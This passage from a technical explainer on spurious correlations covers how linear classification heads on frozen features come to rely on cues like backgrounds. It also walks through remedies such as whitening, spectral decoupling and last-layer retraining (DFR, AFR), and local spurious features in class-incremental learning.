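$$\hat{w} = \left(\tfrac{1}{21},\, \tfrac{4}{21},\, \tfrac{2}{21}\right) \approx (0.048,\, 0.190,\, 0.095).$$

The counterexample scores $\frac{1}{21} - \frac{20}{21} + \frac{40}{21} = 1$, so training accuracy is perfect. But the head has memorised the example through its noise. A new conflicting example without that noise scores $-\frac{19}{21} \approx -0.90$, almost as bad as if the training set had no counterexample.

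The noise does not have to be this large. With noise of size $s$, a new conflicting example scores

$$\frac{100 - 24s^2}{100 + 26s^2},$$

which is negative once $s$ exceeds about 2, or twice the size of the core feature. More counterexamples do help, because memorising each one requires another weight, while the core feature serves them all at once. With $k$ counterexamples, each with its own noise coordinate of size 20, the score of a new one is $(k - 96)/(k + 104)$. The head then needs more than 96 counterexamples to classify new ones correctly. The number of ordinary examples does not appear in the formula, which may be one reason why the number of counterexamples can matter more than their share of the training set.

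Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, observed memorisation of this kind on Waterbirds. They trained logistic regressions on between 1 and 10,000 random nonlinear combinations of features from a frozen ResNet-18, with a loss that gave all four groups equal total weight. The model with 90 combinations had the highest worst-group accuracy on test pictures, 73.4%, even though it misclassified 17.7% of the worst group in training. Models with enough combinations to fit every training picture reached at most 57.6% worst-group test accuracy, although their average accuracy was higher.

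Simulations support the explanation. Sagawa and colleagues generated 3,000 examples, 90% of them with matching core and spurious attributes, and found the same pattern. The worst-group error was 28.5% at best and about 55% for very large models. Large models no longer did worse than small ones on the worst group when the spurious features were replaced with uninformative noise, or when the groups were the same size. A long feature vector is therefore harmful only when a spurious feature fits most of the data.

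Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues make the same point about neural networks in general in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024). Once a network has fitted the majority with a spurious feature and memorised the exceptions, its training loss is close to zero, so little gradient remains to move it towards a better rule. To address this, they adjust the network's scores during training using predictions on held-out examples, which a model cannot have memorised.

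### Whitening

Holstege and colleagues derived the preference for high-variance features for any dataset, by rewriting the maximum-margin problem in whitened coordinates. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along the $k$-th principal direction, and let $v_k$ be the weight that the head gives to that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. The scores are the same in both descriptions, but the quantity that the maximum-margin solution minimises becomes

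$$\lVert w \rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k} .$$

A direction with a variance of 25 therefore costs 1/25 as much as one with a variance of 1, for the same effect on the scores. The usual L2 penalty has the same bias at any strength. If the features are whitened before training, every $\lambda_k$ equals 1 and the discount disappears. (Some of the covariance-based class statistics used in continual learning rescale features in a similar way.)

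Whitening doesn't change the result in the first case above, where the spurious feature always matches the label, because rescaling can't separate two features that always vary together. The inputs (1, 5) and (−1, −5) lie on a single line, so whitening reduces them to one number, equal to $y$, and the head gives it a weight of 1. In terms of the original features, the weights are again (1/26, 5/26), and the conflicting example still scores −0.92.

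Whitening also leaves the two cases with a counterexample unchanged. Holstege and colleagues show that whitening amounts to minimising the average squared margin, again with every margin at least 1, which penalises margins larger than necessary. In all three cases every training example already has a margin of exactly 1, so the average cannot go any lower.

The result is different if the noise is not private to the counterexample. If the ordinary examples also have noise of +5 or −5 in the third coordinate, while the counterexample still has 20, the maximum-margin weights are about (0.11, 0.30, 0.12). These weights give half of the ordinary examples a margin of 2.18 and misclassify new conflicting examples. The whitened head instead learns (1, 0, 0), the only weights that give every training example a margin of exactly 1. Memorising the counterexample now changes the scores of the other examples,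 and whitening penalises those changes.

Holstege and colleagues' theorem covers a more realistic version, in which the core and spurious features are noisy too and every example has noise in many further coordinates. The noise coordinates outnumber the examples, and both numbers grow without limit. After whitening, the head's weights on the core and spurious features approach fixed values at which the core feature counts for more. Enlarging the spurious feature makes no difference, because its weight shrinks in proportion. From these values, the average score of a conflicting example works out as

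$$\frac{1 - c}{1 + \sigma^2 - c},$$

where $c$ is the correlation between the label and the spurious attribute, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the core feature. With 90% of examples matching ($c = 0.8$) and $\sigma = 0.1$, as in their simulation, the score is about 0.95. It falls to zero as the counterexamples disappear, which agrees with the two-feature example.

On real data, whitening significantly improved accuracy on both CelebA and Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by the 13.5 points mentioned earlier. Holstege and colleagues did not use group labels, even to choose the strength of the L2 penalty. Scaling each coordinate to unit variance without removing the correlations between coordinates left worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds 23.6 points lower than whitening did.

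On MultiNLI, whitening made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues measured the variance of the features along the head's weight vector and found that it fell on MultiNLI too, so whitening had moved the head to lower-variance directions without making it more robust. They suggest that negation words, the spurious cue in this dataset, may not correspond to a high-variance direction, and that the head may have to use them to classify some pairs correctly. Whitening removes a preference for high-variance directions, so it may not help when the spurious feature does not have high variance, and it could do harm when the core feature does.

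Whitening also becomes unreliable when there are about as many features as examples. Some directions then have almost no variance in the training data, and whitening scales them up enough that the head can use them to memorise the training examples. Holstege and colleagues reduce the problem with an estimator that adjusts the measured variances.

Other methods make margins more equal by changing the loss. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli and colleagues used losses that start to rise again once a margin becomes too large. On artificial data, a linear model trained with the ordinary loss did no better than guessing on the test set after 100,000 passes through the training data. With one of the new losses, it reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes.

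### Gradient starvation

The maximum-margin result describes where training ends. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) studies how one feature can stop another from being learned during training. An example's contribution to the weight update is proportional to $1/(1 + e^{m})$, where $m$ is its margin. This factor is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is zero, and less than 0.01 once the margin reaches 5. If a strong feature has produced that margin by itself, the example then contributes little to the head's learning of any other feature.

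Pezeshki and colleagues define the effect through the strength $s_1$ of one feature in the data and the trained model's response $r_2$ to another. The first feature starves the second if

$$\frac{d r_2}{d (s_1^2)} < 0 ,$$

so that strengthening the first feature weakens the final response to the second. They prove that this happens when a model trained with the logistic loss and a small L2 penalty has two weakly coupled features of unequal strength. Their proof covers networks so wide that they behave like linear models, which makes it relevant to heads on frozen features. They define features as separate directions of variation, so two cues that always occur together, like those in the first case above, count as a single feature.

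Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on the weights with a penalty on the scores, $\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i (w \cdot x_i)^2$ for a linear head. Holstege and colleagues show that for a linear head on centred features, this is equivalent to whitening the features and then applying an ordinary L2 penalty. Spectral decoupling therefore cannot help a frozen head when the core and spurious features always vary together. It did help at full correlation in Lesort's experiments, but there the extractor was still training and replay supplied pictures with other colours.

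Pezeshki and colleagues tested spectral decoupling on whole networks. In one task, the network had to tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The colour of the digits matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images but in 10% of test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training and 68.4% with spectral decoupling, close to the 73.0% of a network trained without colour. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. The digit result is optimistic because they used the test data to choose the settings of every method. The version used on CelebA had four settings to tune.

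The networks trained with spectral decoupling still used colour. On blank images that showed only the colour, they scored 9.4%, the same as networks trained in the ordinary way. But they were less confident about colour and had also learned the shapes of the digits, so shape usually determined their predictions when both were present. An invariant method that ignored colour scored 49.6% on the blank images, about the same as guessing.

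Starvation can also be harmless when the strong feature still predicts the label at test time, and leaving the weaker features unlearned may then prevent overfitting. The theory explains why a classifier can fail to learn a useful feature even when no feature is spurious, but it cannot be used to identify which features will no longer predict the label at test time.

### Geometric and statistical skews

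In the example with one clean counterexample, the maximum-margin head used only the core feature. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found that linear classifiers still relied on the spurious feature in easy tasks, where a linear boundary on the core features predicts the label perfectly and the core features are independent of the spurious feature within each class. Nagarajan and colleagues traced this reliance to two properties of the training data.

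They call one of them geometric skew. Using random features of handwritten digits and of CIFAR-10 pictures, they confirmed that fitting more examples requires larger weights. They do not explain this, but suspect that larger samples contain more difficult examples. Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights on the core features that classify the whole training set with margin 1, and $w_{\text{min}}$ the smallest that do so for the counterexamples alone. Since counterexamples are few, $w_{\text{min}}$ has a much smaller norm. Fitting the majority with the spurious feature and the counterexamples with $w_{\text{min}}$ therefore takes smaller weights than fitting everything with $w_{\text{all}}$.

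Writing $R = \lVert w_{\text{min}} \rVert / \lVert w_{\text{all}} \rVert$, they give bounds on the weight of a spurious feature with values +1 and −1:

$$1 - 2\sqrt{R} \ \le\ w_{\text{sp}} \ \le\ \frac{1}{R} - 1 .$$

If $R$ is 0.01, the weight on the spurious feature is at least 0.8, so reversing that feature lowers an example's margin by at least 1.6. If $R$ is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. Memorising a counterexample through private noise is an extreme case of the same trade-off, but the theorem requires neither private noise nor a spurious feature with larger variance than the core features.

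Statistical skew comes from the frequencies of the examples and the slow convergence of gradient descent. If a core feature equals $y$ and a spurious feature $a$ matches $y$ in a fraction $p$ of the training examples, the maximum-margin solution gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the spurious feature a weight of 0 for every $p$ below 1. But the first steps of training count all examples almost equally, so they increase the spurious feature's weight in proportion to $2p - 1$.

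For the closely related exponential loss, $e^{-m}$, the weights can be calculated exactly when training starts from zero and takes very small steps. The spurious weight settles at $\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ and never shrinks, while the core weight grows roughly as $\ln t$. With $p = 0.95$, the spurious weight is 24% of the core weight at $t = 1{,}000$ and still 11% at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this ratio decays as $1/\ln t$ for all their easy tasks without geometric skew, and that convergence is slower when the correlation is stronger. Whitening would remove the problem in this two-feature example because even the first step would go in the direction (1, 0).

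To isolate statistical skew in neural networks, they made two copies of a set of images. One copy had a spurious feature that matched the labels, and the other had a feature that contradicted them. They then duplicated the matching copy until it was ten times as large. Duplicates do not change the maximum-margin solution, yet networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the spurious feature, for both digits and CIFAR-10 images.

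### Which cause is at work on Waterbirds

These explanations imply different remedies. Longer training, or repeated copies of the same counterexamples, should reduce statistical skew. Neither should reduce geometric skew or the classifier's reliance on a high-variance feature, because both persist in the maximum-margin limit. New and varied counterexamples should reduce geometric skew, because they are harder to fit with small weights.

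Several causes seem to act together on Waterbirds. The effect of whitening suggests that the background has high variance in the features. Sagawa and colleagues' large models had low worst-group accuracy even though the loss gave every group equal weight, so unequal group frequencies cannot have been the only problem. Multiplying an example's loss by a constant is like repeating the example, which does not change the maximum-margin solution once the model fits all the data.

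Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, therefore require larger margins for rare groups instead of only giving them more weight. The extra margin for a picture is the logarithm of the ratio of the other class's count to its own class's count on the same background. Waterbirds has 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds on land, so a waterbird on land needs an extra margin of $\ln(3498/56) \approx 4.1$. Their method estimates the groups from the predictions of a deliberately biased network, so it depends on how well that network picks up the spurious feature.

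## Retraining the classifier on balanced data

Changing the examples the head trains on can also correct it. If the background matches the bird in only half of them, the background no longer predicts the label. In the earlier example where the extractor outputs one number for the bird and one for the background, logistic regression gave the background a weight of $\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94$. On balanced data that weight is $\ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} = 0$. With the extractor that recognises the bird 90% of the time, accuracy on mismatched pictures then rises from 0% to 90%, although the extractor has not changed. Accuracy on data like the original training set falls from 95% to 90%, because the background predicts the label more accurately than the bird output there.

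### Deep Feature Reweighting

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson turned this idea into a method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). The method, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues later used on satellite images, has four steps:

1. Train the whole network on the training set in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the head and freeze the extractor.
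3. Assemble a small set of held-out examples in which every group is equally common, and compute their features.
4. Fit a new linear head to these features by logistic regression.

The balanced set contains every validation example from the smallest group and an equal number from each of the other groups. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 pictures each, so the balanced set has 532, compared with 4,795 training pictures. In CelebA, the smallest validation group is 182 pictures of blond men, so the balanced set has 728 pictures, compared with 162,770 training pictures.

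A ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 features, so a head could easily memorise 532 examples. To prevent this, Kirichenko and colleagues add a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. They also fit ten heads on different random balanced subsets and average their weights. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

They tested the method on two image datasets and two text datasets. In CivilComments, the task is to recognise toxic online comments, and the spurious feature is the mention of a group such as women or Muslims.

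| Dataset | Worst group, original head | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, GroupDRO | Average, original head | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

DFR roughly matches GroupDRO with far fewer group labels. Average accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the training data, drops for the reason given in the toy example. If the spurious correlation persists in deployment, removing the classifier's reliance on it would therefore reduce accuracy.

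### The bird was already in the features

The new head receives the same features as the old one, so the extractor must already have represented the bird well enough for 92.9% accuracy, and the original head had weighted that information badly.

Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by replacing the background of the test pictures with plain grey, without retraining anything. One network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% on the normal pictures to 93.7% on the grey ones. For a network trained without any mismatched pictures, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both results were close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start.

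They also found that a network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network therefore processed the two cues almost independently, and the background's score could outweigh the bird's even when the network recognised the bird correctly.

These networks had started from ImageNet weights, so the knowledge of birds might have come from pretraining or from Waterbirds. Separating the two stages gives different answers for the two image datasets:

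| Extractor | Waterbirds, worst group after DFR | CelebA, worst group after DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on the dataset | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Pretrained on ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Trained on the dataset only | 53.9% | 85.0% |

Waterbirds is too small for a network to learn much about birds from it, and most of the useful features came from ImageNet. CelebA has enough faces for a network to learn about hair without pretraining. The 88.7% is above the ceiling of about 83% that Darbinyan and colleagues estimated for a frozen ResNet-50, perhaps because they fitted their heads without regularisation.

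A network can represent a core feature even when training does not require it to use that feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from random weights on pictures of coloured digits in which colour always matched the label. Worst-group accuracy was 0% with the original head and 77.3% after DFR, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation.

Refitting the head on balanced data does not always work. In another test, each picture had a simple handwritten digit in its top half and a photograph of a car or truck in its bottom half. The label depended on the vehicle, but the digit matched the label in every training picture. Refitting the head then did only about as well as it did on features from a network that had never seen a vehicle (61.4%). When the digit matched the label in 99% of training pictures, the network did learn to represent the vehicles.

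### Why the balanced examples should be new to the extractor

The training sets also contain mismatched examples, so one could retrain the classifier on balanced training data instead of validation data. Doing so gave 90.2% on Waterbirds but only 80.7% on CelebA. The extractor has already trained on those examples and may have fitted their peculiarities, so their features differ from those of new pictures in the same group.

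Kirichenko and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the rare groups from the extractor's training data and using them only to fit the head. On CelebA, the original head did much worse, at 21.7%, because the network's training data contained no blond men, but the refitted head reached 89.0%. For this extractor, the blond men were more useful when used only to fit the head.

Balancing the data by discarding examples also worked better than sampling the rare ones more often. Worst-group accuracy on the CelebA validation data was 88.3% with discarding and 67.7% with oversampling. This agrees with the theory that repeating examples does not change the maximum-margin solution, although the two procedures also differed in regularisation and head averaging.

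### Refitting the head to measure the features

Refitting the head removes most of the effect of a bad weighting, so it can be used to measure the quality of the features. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses it to test whether specialised training methods produce better features or only better heads.

On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave 68.8% worst-group accuracy and GroupDRO gave 90.6%. Refitting the head on balanced data changed these figures to 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no specialised method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once both had refitted heads. Refitting did not improve the best GroupDRO models, because GroupDRO had already found a nearly optimal head. The exception was satellite images, where the new head could also adapt to later years.

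Without early stopping, some models lost worst-group accuracy late in training, but refitting the classifier on balanced data recovered it. Their classifiers had come to rely more on the spurious feature, while the core feature remained in the representation.

Architecture and pretraining, by contrast, had a large effect. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 models on Waterbirds, 78 on CelebA and 40 on WILDS-FMoW, the satellite dataset. Their best results came from ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet. After refitting, worst-group accuracy was 97.2% on Waterbirds, 92.2% on CelebA and 50.6% on WILDS-FMoW, where the best published result had been 47.6%. They found no qualitative difference between convolutional networks and transformers, although Ghosal and colleagues' comparison had suggested one.

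The refitted heads trained on the validation data, while most competing methods used it only to choose settings, so the comparison behind these records is not entirely equal. On WILDS-FMoW, the validation images come from the same years as the test images, so refitting on them also helps with the change over time.

Performance on Waterbirds depends heavily on the pretraining data. With a refitted head, a ConvNeXt reached 94.0% when its features had not been trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% when they had. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a main test of feature learning, especially for models with large-scale pretraining. On CelebA, training on the dataset improved the features more, raising the best result from 88.3% to 92.2%.

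### Methods that need fewer group labels

DFR requires someone to know the spurious attribute and label several hundred examples for it. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) uses the original model's mistakes instead of these labels. If a model relies on the background, the pictures it gets wrong will mostly be mismatched ones.

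Their method, AFR, trains the whole network on 80% of the training data and refits the head on the remaining 20%. The split matters because a network eventually fits nearly all of its own training examples, so its mistakes there reveal little. Each held-out example $i$ gets the weight

$$\mu_i \propto \beta_{y_i}\, e^{-\gamma \hat{p}_i},$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that the original model gave to the correct label, and $\beta_{y_i}$ is larger for rarer classes. The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly the method favours mistakes. At $\gamma = 4.4$, an example with $\hat{p} = 0.1$ has about 34 times the weight of one from the same class with $\hat{p} = 0.9$. A further penalty keeps the new head close to the old one.

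On Waterbirds, this value of $\gamma$ gave the four groups 23%, 15%, 31% and 31% of the total weight, which is close to balanced. Worst-group accuracy was 90.4%, only 2.5 points below DFR. On CelebA, it was 82.0%, compared with 88.3% for DFR.

Qiu and colleagues traced the weaker CelebA result to the weights. The group with the second-lowest accuracy is 14 times as large as the group of blond men, so any rule that gives more weight to misclassified examples gives most of the extra weight to the larger group. When they used true group labels to balance the weights, worst-group accuracy rose to as much as 86%. They also trained a neural network to find better weights from the original model's predictions and the class labels, but it could not balance the groups either, apparently because the predictions lack the necessary information.

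Unlike whitening, AFR still uses group labels on validation data to choose its settings, though it may need very few. On Waterbirds, AFR achieved nearly its full improvement with about five labelled pictures, while DFR with so few examples did worse than ordinary training. With many labels, DFR can outperform AFR, as it did on CelebA.

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), designed for models such as CLIP, uses the class names instead. It removes the directions that correspond to the class names from the image features, then trains a classifier on what remains. Because much of the class information is gone, this classifier has to rely on other cues, such as the background, and its predictions provide estimated group labels. The method then trains a linear head on these estimated groups, correcting for their unequal sizes, and combines the weights of the groups within each class. It needs no group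 labels for training, but it depends on how well the text embeddings of the class names capture the core features.

### Spurious reliance that remains

A classifier can still rely on the spurious feature when it has high worst-group accuracy after refitting. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) found that, on medical data, DFR could improve worst-group accuracy while leaving the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

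The original DFR experiments on ImageNet suggest the same conclusion. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the head of a ResNet-50 on pictures that combined objects with random backgrounds. On new pictures of this kind, the share of predictions that matched the background instead of the object fell only from 14.8% to 11.2%.

Another test used pictures in which shape and texture suggest different classes, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The original network followed the shape in 21.4% of its decisions. Refitting the head on pictures whose normal textures had been replaced with those of paintings raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the same pictures gave 81.4%. The original features apparently represented texture much better than shape.

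### Changing the extractor as well

Refitting the head leaves the extractor unchanged. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CelebA with six methods. To find out how a later head would use the same features, they froze the extractors and fitted new heads, one on the original, biased training data and another on group-balanced validation data.

They repeated this with extractors trained under an additional penalty, which they call BFR. For each class $c$, it pulls together the average features of men and women:

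$$L = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \frac{\lVert \mu_{c,\text{men}} - \mu_{c,\text{women}} \rVert^2}{d},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $d$ is the number of features and $\mu$ is an average feature vector. The penalty requires gender labels for the training data. The table shows three of the six methods, with and without it. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe trained to predict gender from the frozen features.

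| Training of the extractor | Worst group, biased head | Worst group, balanced head | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.0% | 83.3% | 93.2% |
| Ordinary + BFR | 44.6% | 81.3% | 80.0% |
| DFR, first stage | 42.2% | 80.2% | 91.9% |
| DFR, first stage + BFR | 44.4% | 79.8% | 67.5% |
| GroupDRO | 40.7% | 81.3% | 92.5% |
| GroupDRO + BFR | 64.1% | 84.4% | 72.2% |

Without the penalty, the method used to train the extractor hardly matters. GroupDRO's own head had 86.3% worst-group accuracy, but a new head trained on biased data over the same extractor did no better than one over an ordinary extractor. This supports Izmailov and colleagues' finding that GroupDRO mainly improves the head. The comparison between heads trained on biased and balanced data is less exact, because Deng and colleagues also used different optimisers for the two.

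When the head was trained on balanced data, changing the extractor brought no clear gain in this test. The differences were no larger than the variation between the three runs of each method, which was up to six points for GroupDRO with BFR. In a separate comparison on UrbanCars, a dataset with two spurious features, the penalty raised DFR's worst-group accuracy from 78.1% to 83.9%.

On CelebA, the penalty helped most clearly with GroupDRO and a biased head, where worst-group accuracy rose by 23 points. The DFR extractor gained only about two points, even though gender was harder to recover from its features. The probe on those features predicted gender with 67.5% accuracy, not far above the 61.4% that always answering "woman" would score on the test pictures. Gender information alone may therefore not explain the biased head's errors. Only 15% of the training pictures show blond people,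 which also makes a head more likely to predict "not blond" when hair colour is hard to judge.

Deng and colleagues then resumed ordinary training on the biased data for 30 epochs. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 42.6% without BFR and from 88.0% to 44.4% with it. DFR's fell to 43.7% without the penalty and 63.5% with it, though the second figure has a standard deviation of 12.7 points over three runs. For most methods, changing the extractor did little to prevent these drops.

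The penalty can also remove useful information. In the worst case, a probe's accuracy at detecting whether a person's mouth was open fell by 13 points, although this attribute correlates little with gender in CelebA.

### Counterexamples at the same time

All these methods need examples in which the core and spurious features disagree. DFR takes them from the validation data. AFR uses those in a fifth of the training data, which on Waterbirds contains only about 11 waterbirds on land. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* can estimate which examples belong to a rare group, but only if the group has members. BFR has no effect on a class that contains only men or only women, because it needs an average for each to compare.

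The counterexamples must also be available alongside the ordinary examples. In the earlier worked example with a spurious feature of size 5, training on ordinary examples, with features (1, 5) for the positive class, produced the weights (0.04, 0.19). If the head then trains only on counterexamples with features (1, −5), every update is a multiple of (1, −5), and the weights are about (0.11, −0.18) by the time a counterexample scores 1. An ordinary example then scores about −0.78, so the head now misclassifies ordinary examples because it has reversed its use of the spurious feature. Training on both kinds together would have produced (1, 0), which is correct for both.

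## Features that separate the classes only within one task

In a class-incremental sequence, a head may never train on a class together with the classes most similar to it. The head can then rely on features like a violin's strings, which distinguish the violin from a saxophone in the same task but not from a guitar in another.

### Local and ordinary spurious features

In *Spurious Features in Continual Learning*, Lesort (2023) calls a feature locally spurious if it separates the classes within one task but not across all the tasks together. In Lesort's example, the first task contains blue cars and yellow bikes, and the second contains yellow cars and blue bikes. Colour separates the classes perfectly in each task but does not predict the label over both tasks together.

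The definition uses the same correlation $c(D, f, y)$ as the definition of an ordinary spurious feature. Let $D_t$ be the data of task $t$ and $Y_t$ its classes, and let $D_{\text{all}}$ and $Y$ be the data and classes of the whole sequence. A feature $f$ is locally spurious for class $y$ in task $t$ if

$$c(D_t, f, y) \gg c(D_t, f, y') \quad \text{for every other class } y' \in Y_t ,$$

$$c(D_{\text{all}}, f, y) \not\gg c(D_{\text{all}}, f, y'') \quad \text{for at least one other class } y'' \in Y .$$

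Such a feature appears far more often in class $y$ than in any other class in the task, but at least one other class in the whole sequence has it about as often as $y$, or more often.

Local spurious features come from missing data, whereas ordinary ones come from a difference between training and test data and remain even when all the training data is pooled. The blue and yellow vehicles from both tasks together look like the test set, so colour would not help a head trained on all of them at once.

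| Feature | Separates the classes in the current task | In all tasks together | In the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary spurious | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local spurious | Yes | No | No |

During the first task, only the first of these columns is known, so a learner cannot tell the three kinds of feature apart. If the cars are red and the bikes are white, colour could be either kind of spurious feature. It is locally spurious if later tasks include white cars and red bikes, and an ordinary spurious feature if only the test set includes them. Lesort concludes that a learner has to use the features that work for now and revise its choice when new data arrives.

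The definition applies to each feature separately, so it also classifies some useful features as locally spurious. Fur becomes locally spurious for "cat" as soon as dogs appear, because dogs have it too. But fur still distinguishes cats from cars, and a good final classifier may well give it weight, provided that it also uses the ears.

### An example with perfect features

Suppose that a frozen extractor measures five things without error, and that all pictures of a class have the same features:

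| Picture | Fur | Cat ears | Dog ears | Road | Cargo box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A head that recognises cats by cat ears, dogs by dog ears, cars by the road and trucks by the cargo box classifies every picture correctly, so the extractor is good enough for all four classes.

Now suppose that the first task contains cats and cars, and the second contains dogs and trucks. Let each head use the difference between the feature vectors of its two classes. This is the direction of the maximum-margin solution for two training examples if the head also has a constant. It gives

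$$w_{\text{cat}} = (2, 1, 0, -4, 0), \qquad w_{\text{dog}} = (2, 0, 1, 0, -1),$$

with $w_{\text{car}} = -w_{\text{cat}}$ and $w_{\text{truck}} = -w_{\text{dog}}$. Each head classifies both classes of its own task correctly.

To combine the heads, we drop the constants and scale all four weight vectors to unit length, so that no class wins merely because its weights are larger. A cat then scores

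$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{21}} \approx 1.09 \ \text{ as a cat}, \qquad \frac{4}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 1.63 \ \text{ as a dog}.$$

The combined classifier calls every cat a dog, although it still gets dogs, cars and trucks right.

The cat head goes wrong because it relied on the absence of a road. The road weight makes up 16/21 of the squared length of $w_{\text{cat}}$, but it adds nothing to a cat's score and cannot separate cats from dogs, because neither appears with a road. With weights on fur and cat ears alone, the cat would score $5/\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$ and be classified correctly.

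The error also depends on the size of the road feature. If it were 1 instead of 4, the cat would score 2.04 as a cat and be classified correctly. The classifier starts to misclassify cats once the road feature exceeds about 2.1. The maximum-margin solution gives more weight to larger features, so a large local spurious feature is more harmful than a small one.

The error also depends on how we combine the heads. Without the scaling, a cat scores 5 as a cat and 4 as a dog, so it is classified correctly. Suppose instead that we keep the constants and give each head the smallest weights for which its two scores differ by 1 on every training picture. An ordinary cat then scores 0.50 as a cat and 0.33 as a dog, but a cat with slightly thicker fur (3 instead of 2) scores 0.60 as a cat and 0.67 as a dog, so it is misclassified. The extra fur raises the dog score more than the cat score because most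 of the cat head's weight is on the road.

### Lesort's class-incremental experiment

Lesort looked for this effect without adding artificial cues such as the coloured squares of Spurious CIFAR2. He used four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CUB-200 (bird species), Oxford Flowers and Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds). He split each into five tasks with no classes in common. For CIFAR-10 he used a frozen ResNet pretrained on CIFAR-100, and for the others he used frozen AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet models pretrained on ImageNet.

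In each task, a linear head learned to distinguish only that task's classes. Lesort then froze the head's weights and moved on to the next task without replay. After the last task, he tested the same weights in a multi-head setting, where the classifier chose among the classes of the picture's own task, and in a single-head setting, where it chose among all the classes.

Forgetting cannot explain a difference between the two results, because later training changes neither the extractor nor the earlier heads. Many papers would still call the effect forgetting, because they measure accuracy on the first task over all the classes seen so far. That accuracy falls as new classes arrive, even though nothing has been overwritten.

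Lesort added controls for two other possible explanations. One is that choosing among all the classes is harder. In CIFAR-10, the classifier must distinguish each class from one other class within its task, but from nine overall. If the correct class scored higher than each other class 95% of the time, independently of the others, accuracy would be 95% within tasks but only $0.95^9 \approx 63\%$ overall.

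To estimate this difference in difficulty, Lesort ran both tests on a nearest-class-mean classifier, which assigns a picture to the class whose average feature vector is closest. The average for cats depends only on the pictures of cats, so it is the same whatever other classes the first task contains. This classifier therefore cannot select features that work only within one task, and Lesort takes its drop in accuracy as a measure of the difference in difficulty alone.

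The other possible explanation is an imbalance between the heads. The score of class $k$ can be written as

$$s_k = \lVert z \rVert \, \lVert w_k \rVert \cos\theta_k + b_k ,$$

where $\theta_k$ is the angle between the feature vector $z$ and the weight vector $w_k$. Training on one task balances the lengths $\lVert w_k \rVert$ and the constants $b_k$ within that task, but one head may end up with larger values than another and win too often. Lesort therefore repeated the experiment with a head that has unit-length weights and no constants, as in the cat example. Its scores are $\lVert z \rVert \cos\theta_k$.

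The linear head did considerably worse on all classes together than within tasks. The drop was about the same for the head with unit-length weights, but much smaller for the class means. Lesort concluded that the heads had selected local spurious features, and that a good extractor therefore does not ensure good feature selection.

### What the controls leave open

The experiment establishes that accuracy can fall a long way without any forgetting. It is weaker evidence about the cause.

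A lower starting accuracy would not explain why the class means lost less. In the calculation above, a classifier that beats each rival 85% of the time would fall from 85% to 23%, a much larger drop than from 95%. But the control cannot show which of two differences between the class means and the linear heads matters. The class means do not select features within a task, and their scores are comparable across tasks because they are all distances in the same feature space.

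Giving the weight vectors unit length does not make the heads' scores comparable either. In the cat example, all the weight vectors have length 1, but cats score 1.09 on the cat head while dogs score 2.04 on the dog head.

There is also a more basic difficulty, which follows from how the heads train. Within a task, the probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_{j \in Y_t} e^{s_j}} ,$$

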